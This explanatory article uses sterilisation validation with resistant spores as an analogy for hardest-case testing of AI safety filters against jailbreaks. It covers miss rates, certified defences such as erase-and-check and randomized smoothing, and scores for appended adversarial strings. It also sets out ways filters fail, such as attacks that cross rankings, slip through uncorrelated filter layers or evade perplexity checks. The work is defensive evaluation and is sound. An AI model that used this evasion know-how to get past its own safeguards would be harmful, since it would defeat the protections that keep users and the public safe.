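# Hardest-case testing of AI safety filters: when stopping the most resistant attack shows that weaker attacks are stopped too

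## How resistant spores validate a sterilisation process, and what a safety filter test measures

A safety filter is one or more classifiers that read an AI model's inputs or outputs and block harmful content. Jailbreaks are inputs written to make the model produce harmful content that its safeguards should stop. Testers can't try every possible jailbreak, because there are far too many and people keep inventing more. In hardest-case testing, they show that the filter stops the attack that is hardest to stop, and infer that it stops the easier ones too.

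Makers of syringes, implants and injectable drugs rely on the same inference. They put a known number of very resistant bacterial spores (a tough, dormant form that some bacteria take) in with the load, run the steriliser, and then try to grow the spores. If none grow, they conclude that any weaker microbes on the product died too. This inference depends on both biology and arithmetic, and a filter tester who wants to use it has to know which parts also apply to filters.

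### Why sampling cannot show that a batch is sterile

A product is sterile when it carries no living microorganisms. To check for them, a laboratory has to put the product or its contents into a nutrient medium and wait for growth, which makes the product unsellable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore held in *Amendments to Sterility Test Requirements for Biological Products* (2012) that a manufacturer cannot in practice show the absolute sterility of a lot without destroying every article in it.

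Testing a sample can easily miss contamination. FDA's 2004 guidance on aseptic processing gives the example of a lot of 10,000 units, 0.1% of them contaminated. If 20 units are tested, the lot passes 98% of the time, because each unit drawn has a 0.999 probability of being clean and 0.999^20 is about 0.98. Under the United States Pharmacopeia chapter *71 Sterility Tests*, a pass means only that the test found no contaminant in the sample examined.

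A rate of 0.1% is a thousand times too high. The European standard EN 556-1 allows a manufacturer to label a terminally sterilised device "sterile" only if the probability of a living microorganism on it is at most one in a million (Lambert, Hansen and colleagues, 2021, *Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors*). A tester would have to sample about three million units, and find none contaminated, to demonstrate a rate that low with 95% confidence. Lambert and colleagues give the same number for leak tests on sterile packaging, and nobody tests that many units in either case.

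So manufacturers test the process instead of the product. They show once, under deliberately difficult conditions, that the steriliser kills the microbes it has to kill, and then check that each later run uses the same settings.

### The biological indicator

Technicians validate a sterilisation process with a biological indicator, a carrier such as a paper strip or metal coupon that holds a known number of spores of known resistance. After the run, they put the carrier into growth medium. Growth means that at least one spore survived.

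The choice of spore depends on the process. For steam it is *Geobacillus stearothermophilus*, which *Positive biological indicators* (Kluck, Havrilla and Young, 2023) describes as the most resistant spore for steam, hydrogen peroxide gas plasma and ozone. *Low temperature vaporized hydrogen peroxide sterilization of 3D printed devices* (Eveland, Antloga and colleagues, 2024) used it for hydrogen peroxide vapour for the same reason. For ethylene oxide, a gas used on products that cannot take heat, the usual choice is *Bacillus atrophaeus* or a suitable strain of *Bacillus subtilis*. Which spore is "most resistant" therefore depends on the process. The comparison is also limited to organisms people normally encounter. *Sterilization of Health Care Products* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2019), a word-for-word adoption of the international standard ISO 14161, warns that some organisms are harder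 to kill than the indicator.

Where the spores are placed matters as much as which species is used. FDA recommends putting indicators at many points in the load, including the places hardest to sterilise, such as long tubing or tightly wrapped packs. A spore in the open chamber would die early, so its death would be weak evidence that a spore at the far end of a narrow tube had also died.

An indicator measures the killing power of the sterilisation process. It does not show that the products around it are sterile, and the Bureau of Indian Standards explicitly says it should not be read that way. Judging whether the products are sterile also requires knowing their bioburden, the living microorganisms present on them before sterilisation.

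### The arithmetic of survival

Under steady conditions a sterilising agent kills a roughly constant fraction of the surviving spores in each minute. The D-value is the time or dose that kills 90% of a population under stated conditions. Each further D-value of exposure cuts the survivors by another factor of ten, and each such tenfold cut counts as one log reduction. If N0 spores start and the exposure lasts t minutes, the expected number of survivors is

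N = N0 × 10^(−t/D)

An older edition of the United States Pharmacopeia's general chapter *1211 Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles* uses a D-value of 1.5 minutes for *Geobacillus stearothermophilus* in steam at 121 °C. The table applies the formula with that value to an indicator holding a million spores and to a product carrying 100 organisms assumed to be equally resistant.

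| Minutes | Log reduction | Expected survivors of 1,000,000 spores | Share of indicators that still grow | Expected survivors of 100 organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 10,000 | 100% | 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 63% | 0.0001 |
| 10.5 | 7 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.00001 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.000001 |
| 18 | 12 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.0000000001 |

When the expected number of survivors per unit is well below one, it is approximately the probability that a unit is still non-sterile after treatment. An expected 0.01 survivors per unit means that about one unit in a hundred still carries a living spore. This probability is called the sterility assurance level, and it equals 10^−(log reduction − log N0). A 12-log reduction of a million spores (log N0 = 6) gives 10^−6, the one in a million that EN 556-1 requires.

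The fourth column is based on survivors scattering randomly across indicators. When the average is one survivor per indicator, some indicators have two or three and some have none. The share with at least one is 1 − e^−N, where N is the average number of survivors per indicator, which gives about 63% when N is 1.

The formula also shows why the most resistant organism matters so much. Suppose 1,000 organisms with a D-value of 0.5 minutes and one organism with a D-value of 1.5 minutes are treated together for 6 minutes. The 1,000 go through twelve tenfold reductions, so the expected number of survivors among them is one billionth. The single resistant organism goes through only four, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving. It accounts for almost all the remaining risk, even though it was outnumbered 1,000 to one at the start.

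All of this assumes that the survivor curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The Bureau of Indian Standards requires the straight-line fit to have a coefficient of determination of at least 0.8 before anyone may use the formulas for an indicator. The line bends for a mixture of species because the less resistant species die sooner than the more resistant ones.

### The half-cycle overkill method

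The most common way to use these numbers is the overkill method. For example, a manufacturer might place indicators, each with a million spores and a D-value of 1.5 minutes, at the points in the load that are hardest to sterilise. Nine minutes of exposure, called the half cycle, is six D-values. This gives a 6-log reduction and leaves an average of one survivor per indicator. The manufacturer then doubles the exposure to 18 minutes for routine production, which gives a 12-log reduction. The expected number of survivors is then one per million units, even if every unit carried a million of the most resistant spores.

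Testers measure survival at the half cycle, where survivors are frequent enough to count, and use the formula to calculate the other six log reductions, so the one-in-a-million chance of a survivor is extrapolated rather than observed directly.

A half cycle of exactly nine minutes delivers six logs, but 63% of the indicators still grow, which looks like failure. A manufacturer who wants to see no growth has to run the half cycle longer, so the full cycle, which is twice as long, delivers more than twelve logs. In this example, a 12-minute half cycle delivers eight logs, only one indicator in a hundred grows, and the full cycle takes 24 minutes.

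Eveland and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 3D-printed surgical guides and anatomical models. They put at least a million spores on each test site, gave the articles half the normal exposure to hydrogen peroxide vapour, and repeated the run three times for each of five materials. Nothing grew at any of the 90 surface sites or the 30 sites inside narrow channels, which are harder for a gas to reach. If the channel sites were equivalent, zero growth at 30 sites means that, roughly, the average number of survivors per site was below 0.1 with 95% confidence, so the half cycle achieved at least seven logs. The sites may not have been equivalent, though, because the channels differed in material and came in two lengths, and the Bureau of Indian Standards cautions against pooling indicators from places where the killing conditions differ.

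The method also assumes that the indicator is harder to kill than the bioburden, and a careful manufacturer checks this. Lorcheim, Lorcheim and Livingston (2026), in *Chlorine dioxide gas sterilization of cold-chain or temperature-sensitive devices*, first ran a cycle deliberately too weak to kill all the spores. They did this to confirm that the indicators in test devices beside the load were harder to kill than both the indicators inside the syringes and the natural bioburden. A cycle that killed everything could not have shown which were harder to kill. They then ran half cycles and set the production dose at double the half-cycle dose.

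### Methods that need more knowledge of the product

Overkill is simple and requires little information about the product, but some plastics, drugs and electronics cannot withstand 18 minutes of steam or the equivalent in gas or radiation. Two other methods are gentler because they replace a worst-case assumption with measurements.

In the combined indicator-and-bioburden method, the manufacturer counts the organisms on the product and measures their resistance. Suppose the count is 100. The example in *1211 Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles* treats those organisms as being as resistant as the indicator spores, although they probably are not. Two D-values (3 minutes) reduce the 100 organisms to one, and six more (9 minutes) reduce the chance of a survivor to one in a million. Twelve minutes is therefore enough, a third less than in the overkill calculation. An indicator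 with a million spores would be unsuitable for this method, because one in a hundred such indicators would still show growth after an adequate cycle. The Bureau of Indian Standards allows smaller indicators for this method, down to 1,000 spores.

The drawback is that the bioburden has to stay as measured. It varies with raw materials, the season and how well the factory controls its process, so the manufacturer may have to keep counting the microbes. If a strain turns up that is more resistant than the commercial indicator, the manufacturer can culture it and use it as the new challenge.

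The pure bioburden method, often used in radiation sterilisation, needs no indicator. The manufacturer gives samples a dose too low to kill everything, to compare the product's own organisms with a standard mixture of resistances that includes some very tough subpopulations. If the product's organisms are no more resistant than the mixture, the manufacturer takes the sterilisation dose from a table. In an example from Lambert and colleagues, a product with fewer than 45 organisms gets a minimum of 20 kilograys. Parts of the load receive up to 31 kilograys, where the chance of a survivor is close to one in a billion.

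### Safety filters and how testers score them

An input filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. A whole-exchange filter checks the request and answer together. Some versions check the entire conversation, which matters when an attacker spreads a request over several turns. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, also describes filters that monitor the model's internal activity, though these need access that an outside customer rarely has. Developers often combine filter types. For example, Constitutional Classifiers, from the AI company Anthropic, cover both input and output.

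An input filter can stop a request before the model does any computation on it, but it has to infer the request's purpose from text that may hide that purpose. An output filter checks the answer itself, which is what does the harm, but waiting for the answer adds delay.

Many filters score text and block anything above a threshold. One of the simplest in the survey by Wang and colleagues measures perplexity, which is roughly how improbable the text looks to a language model. It catches attacks that add strings of machine-generated gibberish but misses fluent, well-written jailbreaks. For a filter that worked on meaning, the gibberish attacks might well be the harder ones to catch. How hard an attack is to stop depends on the filter, just as a spore's resistance depends on the sterilant.

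Testers group jailbreaks into attack types by how they work, such as rewording a request, encoding it or spreading it over several turns. They then report three numbers, which are often confused with one another.

The miss rate is the share of attempts of a given type that the filter lets through. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end with the model giving harmful content, as scored by a judge (a person or another model). An attack succeeds only if the filter passes it and the model complies. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attempts of one type, the filter passes 200, and the model gives a harmful answer to 60 of those. The miss rate is 20% and the attack success rate is 6%. If the same filter is used with a more compliant model that gives harmful answers to 180 of the 200, the miss rate is still 20%, but the attack success rate triples to 18%. Anyone validating the filter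 needs the miss rate, because the attack success rate also depends on the model and can look reassuring when the model refuses what the filter missed.

The denominator of an output filter's miss rate should be the number of answers that were actually harmful. If the model refuses an attack, the filter correctly lets the harmless refusal through, and counting that as a miss would make the filter look worse than it is.

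False refusals are harmless requests that the filter blocks. Wang and colleagues measured them on ordinary prompts from two public collections, one of 805 prompts and one of 1,000. A filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless. Lowering the threshold can only reduce misses and increase false refusals, so a miss rate means little without the corresponding threshold and false refusal rate.

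The judge that decides whether answers are harmful needs as much checking as the filter. In a spore test, a growth medium that fails to revive damaged spores makes a weak sterilisation cycle look effective, which is why the Bureau of Indian Standards asks for evidence that the medium can grow very small numbers of organisms. Similarly, a judge that misses harmful answers lowers the measured attack success rate and makes a weak filter look effective.

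A filter's miss rate can be expressed as a log reduction, the unit used in sterilisation. A filter that misses 1% of an attack type achieves a 2-log reduction against it, and one that misses 20% achieves about a 0.7-log reduction. A 6-log reduction would mean one miss in a million attempts. Exposure time has no exact equivalent. Lowering a filter's threshold resembles lengthening a sterilisation cycle, because neither change ever lets more through, but no known law determines how many misses each step removes. A steriliser's half cycle can stand in for a full one because the survivor formula connects them, whereas a filter's miss rate has to be measured again at each new threshold.

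| Spore test | Filter test |
|---|---|
| Steriliser running a set cycle | Safety filter at a set threshold |
| Bioburden on the product | Jailbreaks that real attackers send |
| Biological indicator | Challenge set: the attacks used to validate the filter |
| Most resistant organism for that process | Attack type with the highest miss rate on that filter |
| Surviving fraction of spores | Miss rate |
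| Growth medium that reveals survivors | Judge that recognises harmful answers |
| Damage to the product | False refusals |
| Exposure time, doubled for a margin | No equivalent with a known formula; the threshold comes closest |
| Sterility assurance level | Probability that a real attack gets past the filter |

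## The conditions under which the hardest case covers the rest

A hardest-case test is only as reliable as the claim that its attack is the hardest to stop. That claim can be stated precisely, and there are only a few ways to support it.

### The inference and the premise that does the work

Let m(a) be the miss rate of a filter f on attack a, at the threshold f will use in deployment. The tester runs attack h and wants to draw a conclusion about a set of attacks S.

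- Measurement: m(h) ≤ e.
- Dominance: m(a) ≤ m(h) for every attack a in S.
- Conclusion: m(a) ≤ e for every attack a in S.

Suppose the filter misses attack h in at most 2% of attempts, and h dominates the set S, meaning that the filter misses no attack in S more often than it misses h. Then the filter misses each attack in S at most 2% of the time. The only risk is that h does not dominate S. Testing the filter against h measures how often it misses h, but gives no evidence that the other attacks are easier to stop.

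HSPA's *Performance Requirements for Biological Indicators* (2026), a lesson for hospital sterilisation staff, gives the same premise for spores, that the indicator has to be more resistant than the typical bioburden. Dominance, like a spore's resistance, is relative. It holds between two attacks for one filter, and the order may flip on another filter, or on the same filter at another threshold. This flip is called a rank reversal.

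A tester who cannot establish exact dominance may still be able to bound the error. If no attack in S has a miss rate more than three times that of h, the upper bound on miss rates across S rises from e to 3e. A measured miss rate of 2% for h then supports the claim that no attack in S has a miss rate above 6%.

A tester can establish dominance by measuring the miss rate of every attack in S, but those measurements already give the answer, so singling out h gains nothing. Testing h alone saves work only when someone establishes the order once and others reuse it. In sterilisation, for example, indicator makers measure the D-value of each manufacturing lot in a special test vessel, and hospitals then run the indicator alone. A filter tester needs either an order that holds from one filter to the next, which only measurement can show, or a reason for dominance that follows from how the attacks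 or the filter are built.

Dominance as defined here also depends only on miss rates, not on which requests get through. Suppose a tester writes each of 100 harmful requests in two forms, h and a, and the filter misses five in form h and four in form a. An attacker who tries both forms gets five requests through if the four are among the five, and nine if the two groups don't overlap. Form h dominates form a in both cases. To cover attackers who switch between attacks, the tester needs a stronger relation, in which the filter misses in form h every request it misses in form a.

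### Five senses of "hard"

People call attacks hard for several reasons, and only one of them supports the inference.

| Sense of "hard" | What it depends on | Where it belongs in a validation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard for the filter to stop | The miss rate on this filter | The dominance premise |
| Hard to devise | The skill and time needed to invent the attack | Estimating who will use it |
| Costly to run | Computation, queries or money per attempt | Estimating how many attempts to expect |
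| Hard for people to recognise | How well the text passes for an ordinary request | Planning human review |
| Harmful if it succeeds | The damage done by the answer | Deciding how low e has to be |

One well-known attack comes out differently on almost every row. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) discusses an automated method that appends a machine-generated string to a harmful request. Inventing the method took research, but reusing its output takes little effort because one string can work for several requests and several models. The strings look like gibberish, so people spot them easily. Yet strings of only 20 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) succeeded up to 84% of the time, even on models such as GPT-3.5 whose internals the attacker could not see. A tester who chose this attack for its technical sophistication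 and ran it against a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, would get an excellent result that showed very little about whether the filter stops other attacks.

Severity is the meaning of "hardest" that people are most likely to adopt without noticing. A filter may miss requests about a mass-casualty weapon no more often than requests about petty fraud. The greater danger of the weapon requests justifies a much lower e, but it doesn't make them a harder test.

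### Where dominance holds by construction

The simplest case is when the attacks differ only in the number of attempts allowed. An attacker allowed 500 attempts can make the same 10 attempts as an attacker allowed 10 and then stop, so a filter that withstands the larger attack also withstands the smaller one. For example, if the filter independently misses each attempt 1% of the time, at least one attempt gets through in 9.6% of 10-attempt attacks and 99.3% of 500-attempt attacks.

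Stopping the hardest attack covers weaker ones only if the attacks are nested, meaning that the larger set of options contains the smaller set. A jailbreak with 40 added words isn't necessarily harder to stop than one with 20, because the extra words may help the filter detect it. The set of jailbreaks with *up to* 40 added words does contain the set with up to 20, so the best attack in the larger set is at least as hard to stop as the best attack in the smaller one. However, a tester's search may not find the best attack.

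Kumar and colleagues apply this kind of nesting to types of attack. They consider attacks that add tokens in a block at the end of a request, in a block anywhere in it, or scattered through it at arbitrary positions. Both kinds of block are special cases of scattering, so a defence that stops every scattered attack up to a given size also stops every block attack up to that size.

#### One score that every attack shifts

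When attacks differ only in how much they lower a filter's suspicion score, any request the filter blocks under the strongest attack is also blocked under the weaker ones, whatever the threshold. Suppose a filter scores each request from 0 to 100 and blocks scores of 50 or more. Ten plain harmful requests score 55, 60, 65 and so on up to 100. Attack A lowers every score by 10, and attack B lowers every score by 25. The filter misses one request under A (the 55) and four under B (the 55, 60, 65 and 70), so everything that gets through under A also gets through under B. If the tester lowers the threshold to 40, the filter misses none under A and two under B, and B is still the harder attack.

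Most classifiers produce a single final score, but that alone doesn't ensure that the hardest case covers the rest. Each attack must also lower the score by the same amount on every request. For example, requests might all start with a score of 90. Attack C always lowers the score by 20, while attack D lowers it by 40 on one request in ten and has no effect on the others.

| Filter blocks scores of at least | Miss rate on C | Miss rate on D |
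|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100% | 10% |
| 60 | 0% | 10% |

At a threshold of 80, type C looks like the hardest case. A developer who tightens the filter to 60 and retests only with type C sees no misses, even though one in ten type D attempts still gets through.

#### Proved certificates

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee about every attack in a defined set, including attacks nobody has thought of. Kumar and colleagues obtained one by wrapping a filter in a procedure called erase-and-check. To catch attacks added to the end of a request, the procedure removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a maximum of d, and runs the filter on the original and each shortened version. It blocks the request if the filter flags any version.

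If an attacker has added d tokens or fewer, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is the plain harmful request. If the filter catches that request, erase-and-check also blocks every version with up to d tokens added. The plain request is therefore the hardest case in this set, although it looks like the easiest. The tester only has to measure the filter's miss rate on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks. That rate was 8% when Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the filter and zero when they used DistilBERT, a smaller classifier they had fine-tuned on prompts from the same public collection.

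Every extra check is another chance to flag something harmless. With up to 20 tokens erased, the procedure wrongly blocked 3% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. The computation also grows with the generality of the attack. For a 100-token input and d = 20, there are 20 shortened versions to check if the added text is at the end, about 2,000 if it is a block anywhere, and more than 10^20 if it is scattered. The guarantee covers only attacks that add text to the plain request. If an attacker rewords the request, encodes it or spreads it over several turns, erasing tokens won't recover it.

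The boundary can be exact. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied image classifiers. Their method adds random noise to an image many times and returns the class that the classifier picks most often. With two classes, if the classifier picks the winner with probability at least p, then no change to the image smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

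can alter the result. Here σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. (A change of size 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white.) Cohen and colleagues also proved the converse: for any change larger than R, some classifier with the same p would give a different answer. The measured probability therefore cannot support a wider guarantee, however the tester argues from it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could certify correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 but only 12% at a radius of 3.

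Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to language models in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, measuring the radius by the number of input elements the attacker has changed. They also report that the success rate of one family of attacks on Llama-3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this is an ordinary test result that depends on the attacks they ran. The certificate covers every variant inside the radius, but a thorough rewording changes most of a request's words and will usually fall outside it.

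A certificate can also rest on a false assumption about attacks. The defence SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. Its original guarantee assumed that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters of its added text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that success rates fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. On one of their fitted curves, nearly 10% of attacks still worked after ten changed characters, and the curve levelled off at about 4%. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that attacks with at least k changed characters succeed with probability at most ε, and estimated ε from attack data. This is more realistic, but an ε estimated from known attacks may be too low for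 a new one, which is the problem certificates were meant to remove.

### Guttman scales and crossing curves

Test designers have worked on the same inference since the 1940s, when Louis Guttman described scales on which passing a hard item implies passing all the easier ones. For example, a pupil who can do long division can presumably also add. Four items allow 16 patterns of passes and failures, but only five fit such a scale: passing none, only the easiest, the easiest two, the easiest three, or all four.

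In a Guttman scale, any test-taker who passes an item also passes every easier one. For safety filters, the items are attack types, the test-takers are filters, and blocking an attack counts as a pass. If attack types formed a Guttman scale for a population of filters, any filter in it that blocked the hardest type would also block the rest. Perfect scales are rare, though, and the ones that come close usually measure something narrow.

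Item response theory replaces the strict rule with probabilities. In its two-parameter version, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ passes item j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of passing it is 50%. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises around b. If all items have the same a, their curves never cross, so the order of difficulty is the same for everybody. Two curves with different values of a always cross somewhere.

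In an invented example, attack X has b = 1 and a = 2, and attack Y has b = 0 and a = 0.5. Attack X is harder by the difficulty parameter, b.

| Filter strength θ | Miss rate on X | Miss rate on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 50% |
| 1.33 | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 18% |

X is harder for a weak filter, but a strong filter misses Y ten times as often as X. A filter that someone is seriously trying to validate is likely to be strong. At high θ the miss rate is roughly e^(−a(θ − b)), so as θ increases, the attack with the smallest a eventually becomes the hardest, whatever its b. Similarly, the species with the largest D-value comes to dominate the survivors of a long sterilisation cycle.

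Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. A statistical test rejected equal discrimination on all eight, and the fitted values of a varied about tenfold within each benchmark. Some of that spread is noise. When they fitted two halves of the models separately, the 25 most discriminating items from one half kept only 68% of their discrimination in the other half on one benchmark and 76% on another, even after a correction designed to stabilise the estimates. A single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between models, while three abilities, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

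These results come from models' own answers to benchmark questions, not from filters facing types of jailbreak, and a suite that includes truthfulness questions was likely to need more than one ability. The unequal discrimination is more relevant because it appears even within benchmarks made up only of harmful requests. The assumption that one order of difficulty fits every filter therefore needs to be checked.

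Psychometricians call a set of items whose curves never cross an invariant item ordering. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2021) report in *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research* that whole sets of items rarely have this property. They analysed 15 statements about climbing stairs, answered by 759 people with leg or foot disorders. At every level of limitation, holding the banister was more common than taking longer, and using a walking aid was more common than being helped by someone. Among low-scoring patients, climbing "in a different way" changed places in the order with neighbouring statements. A filter tester could likewise let one attack type stand for another where their order is stable, and separately test the types whose order changes.

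*The Crit coefficient in Mokken scale analysis* includes a direct check for crossing. To compare two items, the analyst groups the test-takers by their score on all the *other* items and checks whether the same item is harder in every group. For filters, the score would be the number of other attack types they stop. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, also checks whether models from one company are more likely to pass each item than similarly able models from another. It compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic, which is few for this kind of analysis, and anyone comparing filters would probably have fewer still.

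### Failure by temperature

The z-value of an organism is the rise in temperature that cuts its D-value tenfold. In this invented example, organism A has a D-value of 2 minutes at 121 °C and a z-value of 10 °C, while organism B has 0.5 minutes and 20 °C. At temperature T the D-values are

D_A = 2 × 10^(−(T − 121)/10) and D_B = 0.5 × 10^(−(T − 121)/20)

Setting them equal gives (T − 121)/20 = log 4 ≈ 0.60, so the order reverses at about 133 °C.

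| Temperature | D-value of A | D-value of B | Harder to kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 °C | 2 min | 0.5 min | A |
| 133 °C | 0.126 min | 0.126 min | About equal |
| 141 °C | 0.02 min | 0.05 min | B |

Suppose a manufacturer picks A as the indicator because it is four times as resistant as B at 121 °C, then moves to a fast cycle at 141 °C. A 6-log reduction of A now takes 0.12 minutes. In that time B goes through only 2.4 log reductions, so a million B spores would leave about 4,000 survivors even though the indicator test would pass. Raising the temperature kills both organisms faster, but it has a much larger effect on A, just as tightening the threshold in the earlier example stopped attack C completely and did nothing about D. Real indicator organisms have also failed to represent others, sometimes because the sterilant changed.

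### Failure by layers

Many systems put filters in series, for example one on the request and one on the answer, and an attack has to get past both. If the two filters miss attempts independently, the chance that an attempt passes both is the product of their miss rates.

| Attack | Miss rate, layer 1 | Miss rate, layer 2 | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Q | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
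| R | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Attack P is the hardest for layer 1 to stop, and attack Q is the hardest for layer 2. A team that validates the pipeline with P and Q would conclude that no attack gets through more than 0.5% of the time. But attack R gets through 1% of the time, even though it isn't the hardest attack for either layer. Log reductions add up across layers, and the total is about 2.3 for P and for Q but 2 for R.

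The tester could instead multiply the worst miss rates of the two layers, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is a valid bound if the layers miss attacks independently, but it is 25 times too high. Independence is also doubtful, because two classifiers trained on similar data may well miss the same requests. If every R attempt that gets past layer 1 also gets past layer 2, R passes both 10% of the time. With the same overlap, P and Q pass both only 1% of the time, because the stricter layer misses only 1% of each. A tester therefore has to run attacks through the whole pipeline and include some that are moderately hard for every layer.

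### Failure by volume

Even when dominance holds, so that the filter misses no attack type more often than the hardest one, most of the attacks that get through can be of an easier type if attackers use it far more often. Suppose attackers make 10 attempts of a hard type, which the filter misses 1% of the time, and 100,000 attempts of an easy type, which it misses 0.1% of the time. The expected number that get through is 0.1 for the hard type and 100 for the easy one. The hardest-case test correctly shows that no miss rate exceeds 1%, but this bound is not much use here because it allows about 1,000 of the 100,010 attempts to get through. To reduce the expected number of easy attacks that get through to 0.1, the filter would have to miss only one in a million.

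Sterilisation avoids this problem by using an indicator with more organisms than a real device carries, as well as more resistant ones. According to *Factors Affecting the Efficacy of Sterilization* (2008), part of a guideline from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used surgical devices carry between 1 and 1,000 organisms, mostly not spores, while an indicator carries 100,000 to a million spores. A filter's challenge set, by contrast, usually contains a few hundred or a few thousand attempts, far fewer than the filter will face in use.

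### A checklist for the inference

- **Same mechanism.** The part of the filter that stops h must also be the part that has to stop the rest of S. Manglaris, Karipidou and colleagues (2026), in *Ozone as a Next-Generation Sterilization Process in Tissue Engineering and Regenerative Medicine*, warn against assuming that an indicator suited to steam, ethylene oxide or hydrogen peroxide will also suit ozone. A tester can log which component blocked each attempt. If a perplexity check blocked every h, the test has shown nothing about the component that reads for meaning.

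- **Same operating conditions.** The threshold, filter version, languages and conversation lengths in the test should match those in use. In one ozone study that Manglaris and colleagues describe, higher humidity, concentration and temperature each lowered the spores' D-values. Where conditions will vary, the tester should check the order of the attacks at both ends of the range, since agreement at one setting does not rule out a crossing.

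- **Known population.** The tester needs to know how strong the test attacks are and roughly how many real attempts of each type to expect. Stier and Kulozik (2021), in *Submerged Bioreactor Production of Geobacillus stearothermophilus ATCC 7953 Spores*, report complaints from indicator users that resistance varies between makers and even between batches from one maker. A weak batch makes a bad sterilisation cycle pass. A weakly written set of jailbreaks does the same for a filter, even if the attack type is the right one. One safeguard is to keep an old filter frozen and run every new challenge set against it. If it used to miss 30% of this attack type and now misses 10%, the new set is probably weaker.

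- **Representative placement.** HSPA cautions that random or inconsistent placement of indicators can hide weaknesses in the process. For a filter, the equivalent of the hardest place in the load might be late in a long conversation or inside an attached document. The attempts should also travel through the deployed product, because a classifier tested on its own may receive cleaner or more complete text than it does in service.

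- **Complete list of threats.** The conclusion covers the attacks in S and no others. The tester should write S down before the test and record, for each attack type in it, why h dominates it: a nested set, a certificate, a measurement or a guess. The types with only a guess need tests of their own. Attacks invented later, including those that people design in response to the filter, are outside S however low the measured miss rate was.

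## Where the most resistant organism failed to represent the others

Indicator organisms have failed as hardest cases several times. Usually the organism was a sound choice for one process, liquid or way of growing, and people then relied on it for another.

### A mould in sterile cotton

On 8 September 1993 Medical Action Industries recalled cotton sponges that surgeons use to hold back organs and soak up blood. The packages were labelled "sterile", but FDA and independent laboratories had grown fungi from the sponges, including the mould *Pyronema domesticum*. CDC's *Recall of Laparotomy Sponges* (1993) mentions no illness from them. Manufacturers that used Chinese cotton and sterilised it with ethylene oxide gas issued more recalls into 1994.

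One manufacturer found that *P. domesticum* survived standard ethylene oxide cycles, so it was evidently at least as hard to kill with this gas as *Bacillus atrophaeus*, the usual indicator. Researchers who later tested naturally contaminated cotton confirmed that the mould strongly resists the gas, but found that it has little resistance to steam at 121 °C. A manufacturer who had tested the mould only in steam would have ruled it out as a threat.

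The evidence on radiation is harder to interpret. The mould *Pyronema domesticum* has two dormant forms, ascospores (sexual spores) and sclerotia (hard clumps of fungal threads). In *The radiation resistance of ascospores and sclerotia of Pyronema domesticum*, Richter and Barnard (2002) grew and purified each form separately and measured its D-value in kilograys (kGy), a unit of absorbed dose. They compared the results with *Bacillus pumilus*, which manufacturers had used as an indicator for radiation. *B. pumilus* has a D-value of 1.7 kGy, so its 6-log dose is 6 × 1.7 = 10.2 kGy. The table applies that dose to each entry.

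| Organism and form | D-value | Log reduction at 10.2 kGy | Expected survivors of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B. pumilus* | 1.7 kGy | 6 | 1 |
| *P. domesticum* ascospores | 2.83 kGy | 3.6 | About 250 |
| *P. domesticum* sclerotia, one strain | 1.09 kGy | 9.4 | 0.0004 |
| *P. domesticum* sclerotia, another strain | 0.79 kGy | 12.9 | 0.0000001 |

Doubling the dose, as the overkill method does, reduces the ascospores by only 7.2 logs. If every sponge carried a million of them, about 6% of the sponges would still be non-sterile, compared with one in a million for *B. pumilus*. Real cotton probably carries far fewer, but even with 100 ascospores per sponge, about six sponges in a million would be non-sterile, which is still over the limit. A laboratory that had tested only sclerotia would have concluded that a dose sufficient for *B. pumilus* was more than enough for the mould.

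Researchers who tested naturally contaminated cotton found that the mould's radiation resistance was no greater than the bioburden method already assumes. Both results can be right, because the method's standard mixture of resistances includes some well above that of *B. pumilus*, and natural contamination may include the weaker sclerotia as well as the ascospores. FDA also mentions a manufacturer that found the mould resistant to standard gamma doses, but gives neither the dose nor the number of organisms. This is therefore weak evidence against the bioburden method, although *B. pumilus* on its own was not the hardest case for radiation.

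Manufacturers responded by combining processes. One ran a steam cycle followed by an ethylene oxide cycle, and others used ethylene oxide and gamma radiation in either order. FDA endorsed none of these combinations. It told all makers of cotton devices, whatever the origin of their cotton, to do the following:

- Count moulds and yeasts as well as bacteria on the incoming cotton, and repeat the count periodically.
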